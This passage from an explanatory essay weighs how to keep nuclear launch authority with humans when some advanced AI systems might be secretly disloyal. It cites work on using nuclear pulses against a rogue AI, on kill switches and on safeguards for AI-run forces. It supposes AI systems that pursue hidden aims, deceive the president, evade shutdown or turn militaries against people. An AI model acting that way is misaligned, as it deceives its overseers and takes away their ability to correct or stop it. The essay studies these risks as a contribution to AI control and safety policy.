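Sceptics can also point out that armed forces show little public interest in giving AI this power. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for making nuclear decisions. A secret project would not appear among them, but the lack of any such request is still some evidence of the Chinese military's priorities.

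According to AI Frontiers, the larger danger is human leaders who fear falling behind in AI, misjudge a rival's abilities, or have too little time to decide. These problems can arise without a misaligned system. Leaders who believe that the winner of the AI race will permanently dominate everyone else may see each advance by a rival as an emergency. The military value of an AI system, unlike that of a warhead, is also very hard to estimate from outside.

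The sceptics may well be right that human error is currently the larger danger. Human mistakes have already brought false warnings close to national leaders, and no misaligned AI is publicly known to have done so. But AI abilities are changing quickly, so this might no longer be true in a few years. Governments can act without settling the question, because more time for decisions, separate sensor reports and reliable contact between rivals would help against both human error and a deceptive AI. Vermeer similarly recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons because it lowers the risk of extinction whether or not AI is the cause.

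### What the rule is worth if only some AI systems are loyal

A future government might use many advanced AI systems, some of which faithfully serve people while others secretly pursue their own aims, with no reliable way to tell them apart. A human-only launch rule is useful in this case because it does not require anyone to make that distinction.

If a government uses ten AI systems and each has a 95% chance of being loyal, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are loyal is only 60% (0.95¹⁰). If any of the ten could send a launch order, there would be a 40% chance that at least one disloyal system could send one. If the ten are copies of one model, they are probably all loyal or all disloyal, so that chance falls to about 5%, but if they are disloyal, no loyal system is left to raise the alarm. When people keep the launch decision, none of the systems can send the order,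 whether or not they are copies.

Reserving launch authority for humans gives up little. A loyal AI could still defend networks, check sensor data, and advise the president. An early RAND workshop report suggested that an AI adviser with proven abilities could make war less likely by reducing human error. A loyal AI would lose only the power to launch, which people have little reason to give it. The rule also guards against a harm that nobody can undo, since a launched missile can't be recalled, whereas most other harm a disloyal AI could do leaves some chance of repair.

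The rule is probably most valuable when some advanced AIs are loyal and others are hostile, because the loyal systems give people a better chance of receiving accurate information before they decide whether to launch. People would seldom need the rule if every AI were loyal. If every advanced AI were hostile, the rule would keep the AIs from firing the missiles themselves, but they could use other kinds of force or deceive the president with no loyal system to contradict them.

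Keeping control of nuclear weapons gives people little power over a hostile AI. A nuclear threat works against a government because its leaders have cities and lives to lose. An AI can have copies in many countries, including the one making the threat, and it may not value anything a bomb could destroy.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines the most plausible way to use nuclear weapons against software. Nuclear explosions in space would send out electromagnetic pulses that could damage power grids, communications and computers on the ground. He gives four conditions for this to make sense:

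- The pulses would have to disable the electronics that the AI depended on. Nobody can be sure of this without trying it, and the buildings that house large computing centres may provide good shielding.
- The United States would need enough suitable weapons. In Vermeer's example, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse takes about 150 detonations.
- The damage would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight back.
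- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although without prior communication the attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

If any of these conditions failed, the attack could leave people worse off. The last condition also means that an AI could cause a nuclear war just by frightening a government into attempting such an attack.

Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the hostile one. He doubts that any of the three would work reliably, so he emphasises prevention and advance planning with other countries. If the AI runs in a few known data centres, cutting their power would be far better than using a nuclear weapon, as long as people still control the switches. AI companies are building emergency shutdown tools, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*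 (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

Conventional forces may therefore matter more than nuclear ones in a conflict with a hostile AI, and the human-only rule does not cover them. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) argues that officers and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order currently prevent a single mistake or hack from causing a catastrophe. If AI systems replaced them, one misaligned system could in the extreme case turn a decisive share of the armed forces against the people they were meant to protect. People might then still control the nuclear weapons but be unable to use them without destroying their own cities.

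Torges proposes borrowing three kinds of nuclear safeguard for these forces. Authentication would ensure that they act only on genuine orders. Containment would limit the damage from a failure by restricting how much of the force any one system can reach and reducing the weaknesses that several systems share. Checks on the orders themselves would require a second person's consent or allow refusals further down the chain of command. Commanders have good reason to accept authentication and containment, which protect their control, but they often resist checks on their orders. The American president, for example, still needs nobody's consent to launch nuclear weapons.
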